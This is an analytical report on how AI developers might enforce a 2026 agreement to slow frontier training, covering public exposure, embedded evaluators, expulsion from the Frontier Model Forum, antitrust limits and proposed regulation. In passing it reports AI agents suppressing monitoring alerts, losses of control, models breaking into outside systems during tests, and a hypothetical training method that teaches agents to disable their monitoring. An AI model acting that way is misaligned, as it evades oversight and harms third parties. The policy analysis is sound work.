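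Customers don't seem to have left in large numbers. OpenAI's annualized revenue, which projects a recent month's sales over a whole year, passed $20 billion at the end of 2025. The Financial Express' *OpenAI's annualised revenue crosses $40 billion as AI growth accelerates* (2026) reports that it was above $40 billion by August 2026, based on unnamed people who spoke to Bloomberg. Hürriyet Daily News' *OpenAI revenue gap sparks fresh scrutiny of AI valuations* (2026) reports that investor documents cited by the Financial Times put it near $50 billion at the end of September. An earlier figure of about $70 billion was either too high or counted revenue differently.

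None of these 2026 figures comes from published accounts, and they can't show how fast OpenAI, which had also cut some of its prices, would have grown without the attack. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, announced growth of more than 20% in July to staff, but this is weak evidence of the effect of exposure because half the month had passed before Hugging Face disclosed anything. The September figure is better evidence because the attack had by then been public for more than two months, and revenue still appears to have been about a quarter higher than in August.

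Exposure through the lawsuit could also push developers to be more honest, or to put less in writing. California's complaint cites OpenAI's own reports that its agents had suppressed monitoring alerts and that more capable models are harder to supervise. It also alleges that OpenAI had publicly disclosed only 27 losses of control while telling investigators about more than 80.

### Whether recruits and customers reward safety

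Amodei's "Race to the Top" depends on recruits who prefer safer employers and say so to those employers' competitors. He writes that this works "almost without fail", and that customers and the media sometimes have a similar effect. He has seen thousands of candidates, but he gives no figures and has an obvious interest in the claim.

Employees who care about safety are probably a minority. Before OpenAI fired her, Wang guessed that the 1,386 signers of "Pacing the Frontier" were 8–10% of all employees at frontier developers (quoted in thezvi, *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*). A few of them could still damage a developer by leaving if they were hard to replace. But OpenAI remained one of the leading developers after eight people known for their safety concerns left in early 2024. Resignations can also hurt a company that wasn't at fault. The Hugging Face attack contributed to the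 resignation of a researcher at Anthropic, according to KJZZ.

Customers may even prefer a company that breaks a slowdown agreement. Buyers want a secure model, so evidence of hidden flaws gives them a reason to leave. But from evidence that a developer trained its next model too early, they mainly learn that a better product is coming sooner. Hornstein reports in *Anthropic, OpenAI 'Pacing' Spooks Some Startup Customers* that promises to slow down worried some start-ups that depend on these models. If that reaction is common, exposing a developer that broke the agreement could bring it more business.

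The evidence from the stock market is mixed. Shares in several AI companies fell after news that OpenAI's revenue was lower than investors had believed, so investors do punish weak growth. But Anthropic's shares rose sharply on the day it announced its pretraining delay, though index funds were also buying. Investors may not mind a delay of a few weeks, particularly if it makes an accident less likely.

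### Evaluators inside the companies

Embedded evaluators could make exposure more reliable because they would see a breach without depending on a leak. Amodei compares them to the supervisors that some bank regulators place inside banks. To expose a breach, the evaluators need access to the evidence and the right to publish what it shows.

*Clarifying METR's Auditing Role* explains that METR's early work on GPT-4 and Claude was confidential and that METR had no right to disclose its findings. In September 2026, Amodei said that evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI agreed. But as late as 5 October, Anthropic and OpenAI were still seeking strict control over publications, according to unnamed sources in The Indian Express' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*. Anthropic said that this account did not accurately describe all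 of its discussions.

Ten days later, Anthropic announced much better terms for METR. Six METR employees received company hardware, office space and access to internal systems, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. Anthropic is also working with SecureBio, a non-profit that studies biological risks, under more restrictive terms. OpenAI's November pilot involves METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. The terms of Apollo's four-month project appear in thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*.

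| | METR at Anthropic | SecureBio at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it can examine | Roughly what Anthropic's own risk assessors see, except customer data, legally privileged information and model architecture | The chemical and biological weapons chapter of one risk report | Selected models, training data, test results and monitoring systems |
| Who controls publication | METR | Anthropic has to approve | Apollo, which will publish two reports |
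| What the company can remove | Narrowly defined details | Anything, by withholding approval | Confidential information, including evidence for a conclusion, but not a finding merely because it is unfavourable |
| How the evaluator can object | It can question a redaction in public | It has no agreed right to | It can explain how redactions affect its conclusions |

The right to question a redaction in public is valuable because readers at least learn that something is missing. But the evidence a company most wants to protect may be what proves a breach. For example, if Anthropic trained a model too early using a secret new method, METR might be able to report the breach but not the details that would convince a sceptic.

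Apollo's agreement also bars it from publishing what OpenAI's employees say unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm a statement, Apollo can report the refusal. If an employee reveals a broken promise, Apollo can therefore investigate the claim but cannot publish it on the employee's word alone. The three researchers fired by OpenAI object that such rules make it easy for the company to hide things.

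The blogger thezvi argues that OpenAI's pilots fall well short of Altman's pledge of employee-like access. The pilots are brief, limit whom the evaluators can talk to, and do not check whether OpenAI follows its safety practices and commitments. The last gap matters most for a restraint agreement. Apollo may discover that a model deceives its developers, but nobody has asked it to check whether OpenAI trained the model after promising not to.

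Money and access can also make evaluators cautious. Anthropic's first embedded evaluator was Faculty, which is owned by Accenture, a consulting firm that already runs a joint business group with Anthropic. A group of evaluators had argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they examine, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. Non-profit evaluators also depend on developers for access. The non-profits METR and Redwood Research stood by their report on the Hugging Face attack, but said the risk of discouraging developers from inviting evaluators had influenced how they wrote and redacted it.

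### Silence agreed in advance

Public exposure survives renegotiation better than a return to racing does. The companies can stop racing whenever they all agree to, but competitors that forgive the defector cannot make its customers or state attorneys general forget what they have read. Those who impose the penalty can still relent, since customers can come back and a state can settle its lawsuit.

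The companies can protect each other more easily before anything is public. Each may know something damaging about the others, so a company that accuses a competitor can expect an accusation in return. In laboratory experiments, people similarly became less willing to punish others once their targets could retaliate. The companies don't need an explicit agreement to stay silent if each expects the others to keep quiet for as long as it does.

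Anthropic had reason to be careful after the Hugging Face attack, because its own models had broken into outside organizations' systems during tests. California's attorney general was examining Anthropic as well as OpenAI, according to TheWrap's *California Sues OpenAI Over Alleged AI Cyberattacks, Safety Failures*. In his September essay, Amodei described the attack harshly but wrote that it was a mistake to treat it as one company's failure. He may have been right, but his response is also what one would expect from an executive who wanted to avoid trading accusations.

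In August 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI published their tests of each other's public models by mutual consent. Anthropic reported "concerning behavior" in two OpenAI models, and OpenAI found that Anthropic's were weaker at resisting attempts to bypass their safeguards, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic and OpenAI Evaluate Safety of Each Other's AI Models*. Both companies could add that their newer models had improved. Such an exchange is useful when both companies want to take part, but a defector could refuse to continue it.

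A restraint agreement could get around competitors' silence by requiring each developer's evaluators to publish any breach within, say, 30 days, without asking the companies first. No developer would then have to accuse another and risk retaliation. Evaluators who worked at several companies could also check that all of them applied the same standard. However, to protect trade secrets, the companies have discussed barring anyone embedded at one developer from working at another at the same time.

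## Exclusion from shared safety work and the limits set by competition law

Like customers and state officials, developers can punish a company that broke a restraint agreement. They can stop sharing warnings, test results and research with it. Unlike a return to racing, this doesn't require them to take new risks with their own models. But developers share fairly little in private, and competitors that jointly refuse to deal with another company may be breaking US antitrust law.

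### What an expelled developer would lose

AI developers share safety work mainly through the Frontier Model Forum. Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, lists its members as Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. xAI was not on the list, so it could not have been punished by expulsion at that time. The Forum runs a fund for independent safety research, and in March 2025 it announced an agreement for its members to exchange information about threats, vulnerabilities and dangerous capabilities. Sharing is voluntary, and Felstead notes that very few details of how it works are public.

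Developers occasionally test each other's models too, as Anthropic and OpenAI did in 2025. Felstead (2026), in *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations*, points out that the two companies tested only models already on the market, possibly because they feared that sharing unreleased ones would attract regulators' attention. Developers also publish reports on criminals and state-backed hackers who misuse their models, and an expelled company could still read these reports.

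| What developers share | What an expelled developer would lose | What the others would lose |
|---|---|---|
| Private warnings | Early notice of attacks, flaws and dangerous capabilities | The defector's own warnings |
| Joint testing | Competitors' findings about its models | A closer look at the defector's models |
| Published threat reports | Nothing | Nothing, if the defector keeps publishing |
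| The Forum's research fund | Little, since outside researchers do the work | The defector's contributions |
| Drafting of common standards | Its say in the rules | The defector's expertise, and perhaps its compliance |

A say in the rules may matter most, because the White House Accord's signatories agreed to coordinate through the Forum and still have to set their minimum standards for internal controls. A developer that has no part in drafting those standards could end up with ones that suit its competitors.

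The Forum does not appear to have published a procedure for expelling a member. Its founders said in 2023 that members must show a strong commitment to safety, but a company accused of breaking that condition could dispute what "strong" means. Alaga and Schuett propose making a pausing commitment a condition of membership, which would give the other members a more definite reason to expel a company that broke it.

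### Withholding warnings from a reckless company

A company that has just broken a safety agreement may be the one that most needs the other members' warnings. Suppose a member discovers that a common training method teaches AI agents to switch off their monitoring. If that member doesn't tell the expelled developer, the developer may repeat the mistake, and its agents may break into other companies' systems, harming people who had no part in the dispute.

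This also makes the threat less credible. Suppose a serious accident at the defector would reduce its competitor's payoff by 30, as much as the competitor gains from ten years of joint restraint in the two-developer example. If exclusion raises the yearly chance of such an accident by two percentage points, the competitor loses an expected 0.6 a year by punishing. A cautious competitor would probably prefer to send the warning.

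The members could keep sending an expelled developer urgent warnings but refuse it joint research, special access to their models and a seat in the drafting of standards. Felstead also lists computing power for safety tests among the things developers could pool. If an expelled developer bought its own, losing the shared computing power would cost it money but not necessarily make it less safe.

Some safety knowledge is risky to share with a careless developer anyway, because it can also make models more capable. Training models on human feedback, for example, began partly as safety research and then helped make chatbots commercially successful. Withholding a new method of this kind slows the defector down. Members may also stop reporting their own embarrassing incidents if a company with a record of breaking promises receives the reports, so expelling that company could keep the others frank.

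In the two-developer example, permanent exclusion, like public exposure, has to cost a developer at least 0.5 a year to deter a single year of cheating. If the developer keeps racing while the other holds back, it gains 2 every year, and exclusion would have to cost it 2.5 a year, most of the 3 it gets from restraint. Access to warnings and joint tests is unlikely to be worth that much to any developer, let alone one that doesn't worry about safety. Exclusion might deter a single breach by a company that values its standing, but a company that has decided to race would need a stronger reason to stop.

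### When AI companies refuse to supply rivals

AI companies do cut off competitors when their commercial interests are at stake. In June 2025, Anthropic sharply reduced access to its Claude models for Windsurf, a coding software company that OpenAI was reportedly about to buy. Windsurf said it had less than five days' notice. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, said it would be "odd for us to be selling Claude to OpenAI", and added that Anthropic was short of computing power and wanted to reserve it for lasting customers.

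Windsurf had to find other suppliers of Claude at short notice and offered a discount on a Google model as an alternative. OpenAI's purchase of Windsurf fell through in July. Google hired Windsurf's leaders, and another start-up, Cognition, then bought what remained of the company. Windsurf's users got full access to Claude again after only about six weeks because OpenAI was no longer buying Windsurf.

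OpenAI did much the same to Cursor, another maker of coding software, after SpaceX bought it. On 28 August 2026, OpenAI announced that it intended to end Cursor's access to its models and proposed 12 November as the date, giving Cursor about 11 weeks to prepare. OpenAI's stated reason was the change of ownership, which had made Cursor part of a competitor.

Both cases show that a developer will give up revenue to avoid helping a rival, but neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was punishing a safety breach. Giving up revenue is also much easier than giving up safety information whose loss could harm everybody. Anthropic drew this distinction in August 2025, when it withdrew OpenAI's access to Claude for breaking its terms of service but said it would still allow access for benchmarking and safety tests.

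Windsurf and Cursor also depended on models that other companies had built. A frontier developer has its own, so losing access to a competitor's would hurt it much less. It is more vulnerable to losing computing power, which several developers rent from Google, Microsoft or Amazon, all of which also build AI models. But a cloud provider that cut off a developer would lose a very large customer, and if it acted together with other developers, it would risk an antitrust case.

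### What section 1 of the Sherman Act forbids

Section 1 of the Sherman Act prohibits "every contract, combination ..., or conspiracy, in restraint of ...". A court first asks whether there was an agreement. A company acting alone can usually choose whom it deals with, as Anthropic did with Windsurf, although a monopolist has less freedom.

It can be hard to distinguish acting alone from making an agreement. In its charter, OpenAI promises to "stop competing with and start assisting" a careful project that comes close to building human-level AI before OpenAI does. Felstead observes that OpenAI could stop competing without anyone else's consent, but the other project would presumably have to consent to the assistance. That consent could turn the promise into an agreement between competitors to reduce output.

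If there was an agreement, the court has to choose a standard for judging it. Courts judge most agreements by the rule of reason, weighing their benefits to competition against the harm. But they treat a few kinds, including agreements to fix prices, divide markets or restrict output, as illegal per se, meaning that they condemn them without hearing any justification. *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026) raises the concern that a joint pause belongs in this group, since competitors would be agreeing not to develop and release products.

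Felstead supports this with a passage from *NCAA v. Board of Regents*, a 1984 Supreme Court case about limits on televised college football, in which the Court describes output limits as ordinarily illegal per se. In that case, however, the Court applied the rule of reason instead, because college sport cannot exist unless competing teams agree on some things. It still struck the limits down. Developers could argue that safe AI also requires some agreement among competitors, but this argument is harder to win because companies already release AI models without such agreement, whereas a football match needs two teams.

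Even under the rule of reason, a court might not accept safety as a justification. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), the society had banned competitive bidding, arguing that low prices would lead to dangerous work. The Supreme Court called this argument "nothing less than a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act". Congress had decided that competition was good for the public, so the society could not defend its ban by arguing otherwise. Felstead thinks a court might be more lenient about AI, because its risks are catastrophic and fall largely on people who never bought anything from the companies. But a developer's lawyers would have to advise it before any court had ruled on the question.

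### Boycotts and expulsions

When competitors jointly refuse to deal with another company, lawyers call it a group boycott. Three Supreme Court cases suggest how a court might treat developers that expelled a defector.

In *Fashion Originators' Guild v. FTC* (1941), dress designers had agreed not to supply shops that also sold copies of their designs. Their guild sent inspectors into shops, settled disputes in its own tribunals, audited its members and fined any who supplied a blacklisted shop. The Court objected partly because this enforcement system was so extensive, calling the guild an "extra-governmental agency". The designers argued that they were only protecting themselves from wrongful copying. The Court replied that even if copying was illegal, they could not punish it with a boycott.

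In *Associated Press v. United States* (1945), the Supreme Court held that the news agency's membership rules unlawfully restrained trade, even though non-members could still get news elsewhere. The rules barred members from selling their news to outsiders. An applicant that competed with an existing member could also face a large fee and a vote of the membership, unless that member waived these requirements.

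The Supreme Court was more lenient toward expulsion in *Northwest Wholesale Stationers v. Pacific Stationery* (1985). A purchasing cooperative of office-supply shops had expelled a member without a hearing, and the Court decided that this was not automatically illegal. It reasoned that a cooperative needs some rules to function, and that courts should condemn an expulsion without further inquiry only if, for instance, the group has market power or controls something its competitors need.

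Expulsion from the Frontier Model Forum looks more like the stationers' case than the designers' case. xAI has built frontier models without being on the 2025 list of members, which is good evidence that a developer doesn't need membership to compete. But the members include most of the leading American developers, so a court could well find that together they have market power.

The legal risk of an expulsion would also depend on the reason for it. Members could fairly easily defend expelling a company that leaked their confidential warnings, because the exchange can't work if members leak. Expelling a company for training a model too soon would be much riskier, because the expulsion would enforce a limit on training that may itself be an unlawful restriction of output.

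Expulsion also carries more legal risk when it is a stronger deterrent. Exclusion hurts more if customers, insurers or governments start to treat membership as proof that a developer is safe. But companies then need membership to sell their models, so an expelled company has a much stronger competition-law case. If membership matters little, the Forum can expel a defector quite safely, but expulsion is then a weak punishment.

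### Penalties as evidence

A restraint agreement with a written penalty has another legal weakness. Felstead points out that commitments, duties to notify, verification and consequences for defection make a pause effective, but also help establish that an agreement exists and what its terms are. Developers can hardly claim that each decided alone to slow down once they have signed a schedule of penalties, though they could if they had only agreed with each other's published views on safety.

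Developers could leave the penalty unwritten, as some cartels did. But in Cooper and Kühn's experiment, students who received an explicit threat of severe punishment cheated much less than those who received no such threat. Developers are also more likely to disagree about whether anyone owes a penalty if it is unwritten. To reduce their legal risk, they would therefore have to make their punishments vaguer, and probably weaker.

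Developers might reduce the legal risk by each declaring separately, in advance, that they will not share research with any company that an independent evaluator finds in breach of its own safety policy. A court might still infer an agreement if several developers published matching declarations after months of meetings. Felstead considers contracts between each developer and a common auditor more defensible than a direct pact, but notes that one company's failed evaluation would still hold back another company's products.

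An expelled developer could also sue, and a winning plaintiff in a private antitrust case receives three times its losses. If exclusion costs the defector 10 million dollars and the defector has a one-in-three chance of winning, its expected damages are also 10 million dollars. Ignoring legal fees and delays, the expected damages would offset the punishment, and the punishers would pay them. Some developers are willing to bring antitrust cases, as xAI did against Apple and OpenAI in August 2025. Felstead adds that state attorneys general can bring cases when federal agencies choose not to.

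### Buist v. Anthropic

On 18 September 2026, six days after Amodei published his call for pacing, four subscribers to AI services sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google in federal court in Northern California. They allege that the companies violated section 1 of the Sherman Act by agreeing to slow the improvement of competing products. They want triple damages, a court order against the alleged agreement and a jury trial (Stan, 2026, *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*).

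The plaintiffs pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini and want to represent all paying subscribers in the country. They argue that a slowdown makes those subscriptions less valuable. According to CBS News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal deal on AI*, they say the law does not let competitors "decide among themselves that competition is too dangerous", which is the reasoning of the engineers' case applied to AI.

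The plaintiffs rely on press reports and executives' own statements, and the complaint contains no leaked emails or secret witnesses. They describe the agreement as "proposed in public, accepted in public, and confirmed in public". In their account, Amodei's essay is the proposal, and the same-day replies from Altman, Musk and Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis are the acceptance. The plaintiffs do not claim that the companies' safety concerns are fake. That would be hard to prove and, if they are right about the law, would not matter.

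The plaintiffs are using the companies' remarks about antitrust law against them. Amodei wrote that certain safety conversations would need a waiver. Two days later, Altman said OpenAI did not intend to wait for one. The next day, OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, confirmed that the company had been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks. According to Stan, the plaintiffs cite Amodei's request as evidence that the companies knew they were coordinating, and the decision to go ahead without a waiver as evidence of intent.

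This evidence doesn't prove an agreement to slow down. Altman, Musk and Hassabis could each have agreed with the essay without promising to do so, and the companies could have spent those weeks discussing tests or incident warnings. Under the Supreme Court's 2007 *Twombly* decision, plaintiffs must allege enough facts to make an agreement plausible, and similar behaviour by competitors does not meet that standard. The discussions Lehane confirmed help the plaintiffs here, but what the companies said in them also matters. The plaintiffs would also find it hard to show how much a chatbot would have improved in the six days between the essay and the lawsuit.

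By early December, the court had issued only procedural rulings and did not seem to have decided whether the complaint describes an illegal agreement. At the start of October, it had not certified a class, so the plaintiffs could not yet represent other subscribers (Levine, 2026, *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Sued Over Alleged AI Slowdown*). SpaceXAI then tried to separate itself from the case and invoked arbitration. The plaintiffs opposed both moves in late October (Koenig, 2026, *AI Users Say SpaceXAI Can't Split, Arbitrate Slowdown Suit*). The judge refused to let SpaceXAI separate itself, as Mathur-Ashton reported on 16 November (*SpaceXAI Can't Sever Claims In AI Antitrust Class Action*).

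SpaceXAI's attempt to leave suggests that a member under legal pressure may try to distance itself from the others. One way to do that is to show that it never slowed down, so the lawsuit could encourage defection even if the plaintiffs lose.

### The dispute over an exemption

The companies disagree about whether they need the waiver Amodei asked for, and Ferguson, the chair of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), distrusts companies that seek one. According to Business Standard's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, SpaceXAI face lawsuit over 'AI slowdown pact'* (2026), the plaintiffs in *Buist* object to the companies acting as if they already had an exemption, not to their asking for one.

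Much of the disagreement comes from treating quite different activities as one. Sharing a warning about a dangerous flaw is the easiest to defend, and a joint limit on the pace of development is the hardest. A waiver for "safety conversations" would protect the talks but not necessarily the expulsion of a company that broke the resulting agreement. Felstead has collected several possible legal changes, and their value for punishing a defector varies a great deal:

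| Option | Who has to act | What it offers | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| An exemption like the one Congress gave cybersecurity warnings in 2015 | Congress | Lets competitors exchange warnings about dangerous models | Does not cover expulsion or limits on pace |
| A wider version of the law on joint research ventures | Congress | The rule of reason, and single instead of triple damages | The present law excludes agreements that restrict output |
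| New guidelines on collaboration | The Justice Department and the FTC | Shows which agreements the agencies are likely to leave alone | Subscribers, expelled companies and states can still sue |
| A review of one specific plan | The Justice Department, when companies ask | The department's view before the companies act | The same, and the companies have to reveal their plan |

The National Cooperative Research and Production Act, which covers joint research, is probably the most useful starting point. Felstead suggests amending it to allow restrictions on output that demonstrably reduce a specific risk, through a transparent process with a time limit and a review. Congress could write penalties for defection into the same amendment. Single instead of triple damages would also make expulsion safer for the punishers. In the earlier example, the expelled company's expected award would fall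 from 10 million dollars to about 3.3 million, so most of the punishment would remain.

The agencies could move faster than Congress. In December 2024 they withdrew their guidelines on collaboration between competitors, over the dissent of Ferguson, who was then a commissioner. In 2026 they opened a joint inquiry into replacing them, and Felstead reports that several submissions asked the agencies to protect safety work by AI developers. Ferguson's dissent is a modest reason for hope, but he could support clearer guidance and still oppose an exemption.

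Any exemption should be narrow, because a handful of companies already dominate frontier AI, and permission to coordinate their pace could help them protect their profits or shut out newcomers. Felstead, who wants more room for safety work, opposes a general antitrust exemption for AI developers. An exemption for punishments needs particular care, because developers could use the power to expel a reckless competitor against one that merely charges less. An outside body should therefore decide whether a breach occurred.

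### The price of readmission

Suppose the law allows expulsion, and membership is worth 0.6 a year to each company in the two-developer example. A developer that cheats once and is then shut out for good loses 2.4 in today's terms, more than the 2 it gained, so the threat should deter cheating if the developer believes the exclusion will last. But once the exclusion is due, both companies would be better off ending it. Each wants the other's warnings, and the company that kept to the agreement also wants fewer accidents at the defector's laboratories. Letting a company back into a mailing list and meetings also takes almost no effort. If the defector expects to return after a single year, it expects to lose only 0.48 and does better by cheating.

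A fee for readmission could solve this. Like any single penalty due a year after the breach, it has to be at least 2.5 to deter cheating. The defector will pay up to 3, which is what membership is worth to it from then on, so any fee between 2.5 and 3 works. If membership were worth only 0.4 a year, the defector would pay at most 2, and cheating would still be profitable. A fee can keep the members from readmitting a defector too easily, but it can't deter cheating more than permanent exclusion would.

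The fee also has to go to someone who will insist on payment. If the defector pays into the Forum's research fund, the other developers gain little and may waive the fee to get the company back sooner. If it pays them directly, they have a reason to insist, but the arrangement begins to look like the lysine cartel's settlements. *Associated Press* is also a warning, because the rules the Court rejected included an entry fee that fell on competitors.

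Requiring the defector to provide research and access instead of money would be easier to defend. The defector could give the others its unpublished safety research, let them test its next model before release, and accept embedded evaluators with the right to publish any new breach. The other developers would want all of this, so they would be less likely to waive it, and the defector would be safer to readmit. But a company with little safety research to share might find these terms easy to accept.

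The members could also let an outside evaluator decide when the defector has met the conditions for readmission, with a minimum wait of perhaps a year, while both sides keep exchanging urgent warnings. The members would then be less tempted to end the exclusion early, since they would still receive the defector's warnings. But the defector would also still receive theirs, so it would lose only the parts of membership it could most easily do without.

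## Calls for regulation and penalties imposed by governments

A fee for readmission deters defection only if the other developers insist on payment. They could instead leave the punishment to a government, either by asking for a new law after a defection or by reporting the defector to an authority that can already act. A new law would probably come late and bind every developer, not just the defector. A prosecutor can target just the defector, but only if the defection broke an existing law.

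### Restraint that keeps regulators away

Companies sometimes restrain themselves to avoid regulation. *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare* (Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett, 2000) presents an economic model of this. In the model, consumers can push for regulation, but political action is expensive for them, so firms can voluntarily behave just well enough that a campaign is not worthwhile.

Suppose a strict pollution law would be worth 10 to the public and campaigning for it costs 4. If firms volunteer measures worth 7, the law would add only 3, so nobody campaigns. If the cost of campaigning falls to 2, firms have to offer measures worth at least 8 to prevent a campaign. Maxwell and colleagues found evidence for this in data on toxic chemicals. Firms released less of them when membership of conservation groups grew.

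The theory explains why an industry as a whole might restrain itself, but a single company has less reason to, because it can free-ride on the others' restraint. AI developers are in a somewhat different position from chemical firms, because there are so few of them that one company's accident could lead to a law that applies to them all.

### Would a new law hurt the defector?

A law that only required what the companies had already agreed to would not punish the defector, so the threat of such a law would not deter defection. In the two-developer example, the defector would get 5 a year until the law took effect and 3 a year afterwards, which is better than 3 throughout, however fast the legislature works. The injured company's threat to campaign for the law would still be credible, because the company would get 3 a year under it instead of the 1 or 0 it gets while its competitor races.

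A law passed in response to a defection can deter companies from defecting only if it leaves the defector worse off than the agreement did. A fine for the defection itself would do this, but legislatures seldom impose penalties retroactively, and the US Constitution forbids them to do so for crimes. The alternative is a law stricter than the agreement, which would usually also hurt the companies that kept their word.

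Delay makes deterrence harder. Suppose a law takes three years and the defector races alone in the meantime. With δ at 0.8, it gains 4.9 in today's terms. To deter it, the law would have to reduce its payoff by about 1.9 in every later year, nearly two thirds of the 3 a year it gets from restraint. If the defection raises the chance of a law by only 50 percentage points, even a law that took away the whole 3 a year would not deter it.

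The threat of regulation deters a company only to the extent that defecting makes a law more likely. If Congress has a 60% chance of passing a law anyway and a 70% chance after a defection, a company considering defection should count only the extra ten points. This seriously weakens the threat, because the leading developers are already asking for a law and have not made their requests conditional on a competitor's misconduct. By August 2026, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI had each published a blueprint for federal legislation, according to the advocacy group ARI (2026). In June, Amodei called for "more serious and binding regulation" and compared AI to cars, aircraft and medicines, as Quartz (2026) reported.

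A developer could make its support for stricter regulation conditional on a breach of the agreement. For example, it might support a 60-day waiting period now and announce that it will support a 180-day one if any member cheats. Congress could also write the condition into a statute that lets companies set their own limits until an agency finds a breach, then imposes stricter limits on the company responsible. Congress would have to pass such a law before the breach.

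### The penalties Anthropic has proposed

Anthropic (2026) set out possible penalties in its *Advanced AI Framework*, published in June. The framework would cover developers that train models with more than 10²⁵ computing operations and either earn more than $500 million a year from AI or spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research. These companies would have to test for four dangers: biological weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control, and automated research that could make the other three worse.

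| Violation | Proposed penalty |
|---|---|
| Skipping required tests, publishing no safety framework or not reporting an incident | Fines that rise with repetition and with the company's worldwide revenue |
| Lying in the yearly certificate of compliance | A civil penalty |
| Releasing a model without reducing its risks enough | A fine, or a ban on releasing further models until the company corrects the violation |
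| An extreme danger from a model already in use | Restrictions on who can use the model and how |

Anthropic recommends the penalties in the first two rows under any system of enforcement and offers the rest as options. It gives no percentages for the fines, so nobody can yet compare them with the profit from cheating. It also suggests limits on the agency, such as requiring it to ask a court for each penalty, with temporary measures available when a catastrophe is imminent.

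The ban on further releases is the most interesting of these for a restraint agreement because it resembles penance. Unlike with penance, a court would force the offender to stop, so its competitors would not have to threaten a race. However, the ban covers only releases, so a company could keep training its next model and release it as soon as the ban ended.

Amodei's essay of 30 November goes further. It outlines a law with five principles, which Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) and Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* describe in detail:

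| Principle | What developers would have to do | What the authorities could do |
|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | Assess each new frontier model when training starts and when internal use starts, and report serious incidents | Rely on the reports |
| Testing and auditing | Submit models to a government agency or licensed outsiders | Block the release, training or internal use of a model that poses an unacceptable risk |
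| Embedded evaluators | Give outsiders employee-like access | Supervise developers much as bank regulators supervise banks |
| Speed limit on self-improvement | Wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to build its successors, except for safety work | Extend the wait |
| Pacing | Improve safety in step with capability | Block training or release above a capability threshold if safety has not kept up |

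The power to stop training would cover the main activity that a slowdown agreement restricts. The essay leaves the threshold values to a qualified agency. Amodei prefers capability thresholds to a cap on computing power. Capability thresholds would still apply as training methods become more efficient, but violations would be harder to measure. According to Diario TI, he argues that rules should be compulsory because a single company that ignores voluntary ones could endanger the public.

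OpenAI is less clear about what it wants from government. Diario TI notes that the limits on superintelligence OpenAI proposed the same day rely on standards agreed among companies and give government no specific role. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026), a think tank, criticized OpenAI's earlier proposal for a federal law because it was much more specific about overriding state laws (preemption) than about how to measure danger or who would assess it. A federal law that removed state penalties before replacements were in place would do little to deter a company from breaking a restraint agreement.

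### The charge of regulatory capture

Critics suspect that developers ask for regulation to protect their own position. Economists call it regulatory capture when a law or regulator ends up serving the industry it is meant to control. Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the AI video start-up Argil, argued after the November essay that leading developers can afford large legal teams, so they would write the rules and shut newcomers out. He also objected that Amodei had a plan for aligning AI but none for the officials who could switch it off, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026).

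Amodei acknowledged in September that Anthropic is accused of seeking regulatory capture when it advocates regulation. The best reply is that the June framework would put no new duties on a start-up with little revenue and a small research budget. But a company trying to catch up with the leaders would probably have to spend more than $1 billion a year on research, so it would fall under the rules before it had much income to pay for compliance. The objection therefore has some force for well-funded challengers, but much less for small start-ups such as Argil.

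Capture can also produce rules that are too weak. In a model by the economists de Bettignies and Robinson, firms sometimes lobby for inefficient regulation and then profit from looking like good citizens by comparison. Anthropic's record leaves some room to suspect this. Its June framework and Amodei's November essay say that states should generally be free to go further than federal law, but a draft bill from Anthropic that became public in October would have overridden state laws, according to TechCrunch's account in Diario TI. Charlie Bullock of the legal research organization LawAI said that, regardless of what the company's essays said, its lobbying aimed at minimal oversight.

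Either kind of regulatory capture would weaken the threat of punishment. Rules that keep out newcomers would benefit an established defector along with other established developers, and weak rules would do it little harm.

### Congress and the White House in December 2026

The main bill in the House of Representatives is the FRONTIER Act, which the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan introduced on 23 July. It covers developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ operations and deals with risk transparency, audits and incident reports. The original text barred states from imposing new obligations in those areas. On 19 November, Trahan released an outline that would preserve stricter state laws, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026).

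Obernolte had not accepted the changes by the end of the month. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) report in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that the new version would also require disclosure and audits of recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help to build their successors. According to Vedomosti's *Республиканцы в США пытаются закрепить слабое регулирование ИИ* (2026), House Republicans hoped that a bill Obernolte had co-written in the summer would pass before the new Congress met on 3 January.

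Democrats won both chambers in November, with at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate. More than half of voters said in an NBC exit poll that AI and data centres had strongly influenced their vote. Legislators have proposed compulsory evaluation, an emergency "kill switch" and, in a bill from Senator Bernie Sanders, a permanent ban on superintelligence. But legislators had not agreed on the core of a law by 4 December, according to the Associated Press article *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026).

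President Trump could veto any bill the Democrats pass. Overriding a veto takes a two-thirds vote in each chamber, so if every member voted, the Democrats would need the support of about 31 Republicans in the House and 11 in the Senate. Trump encourages the industry to police itself. In March, the White House asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard" on AI. Its framework covered child protection, electricity prices, intellectual property, censorship and education, but it would not penalize a company for breaking a slowdown agreement.

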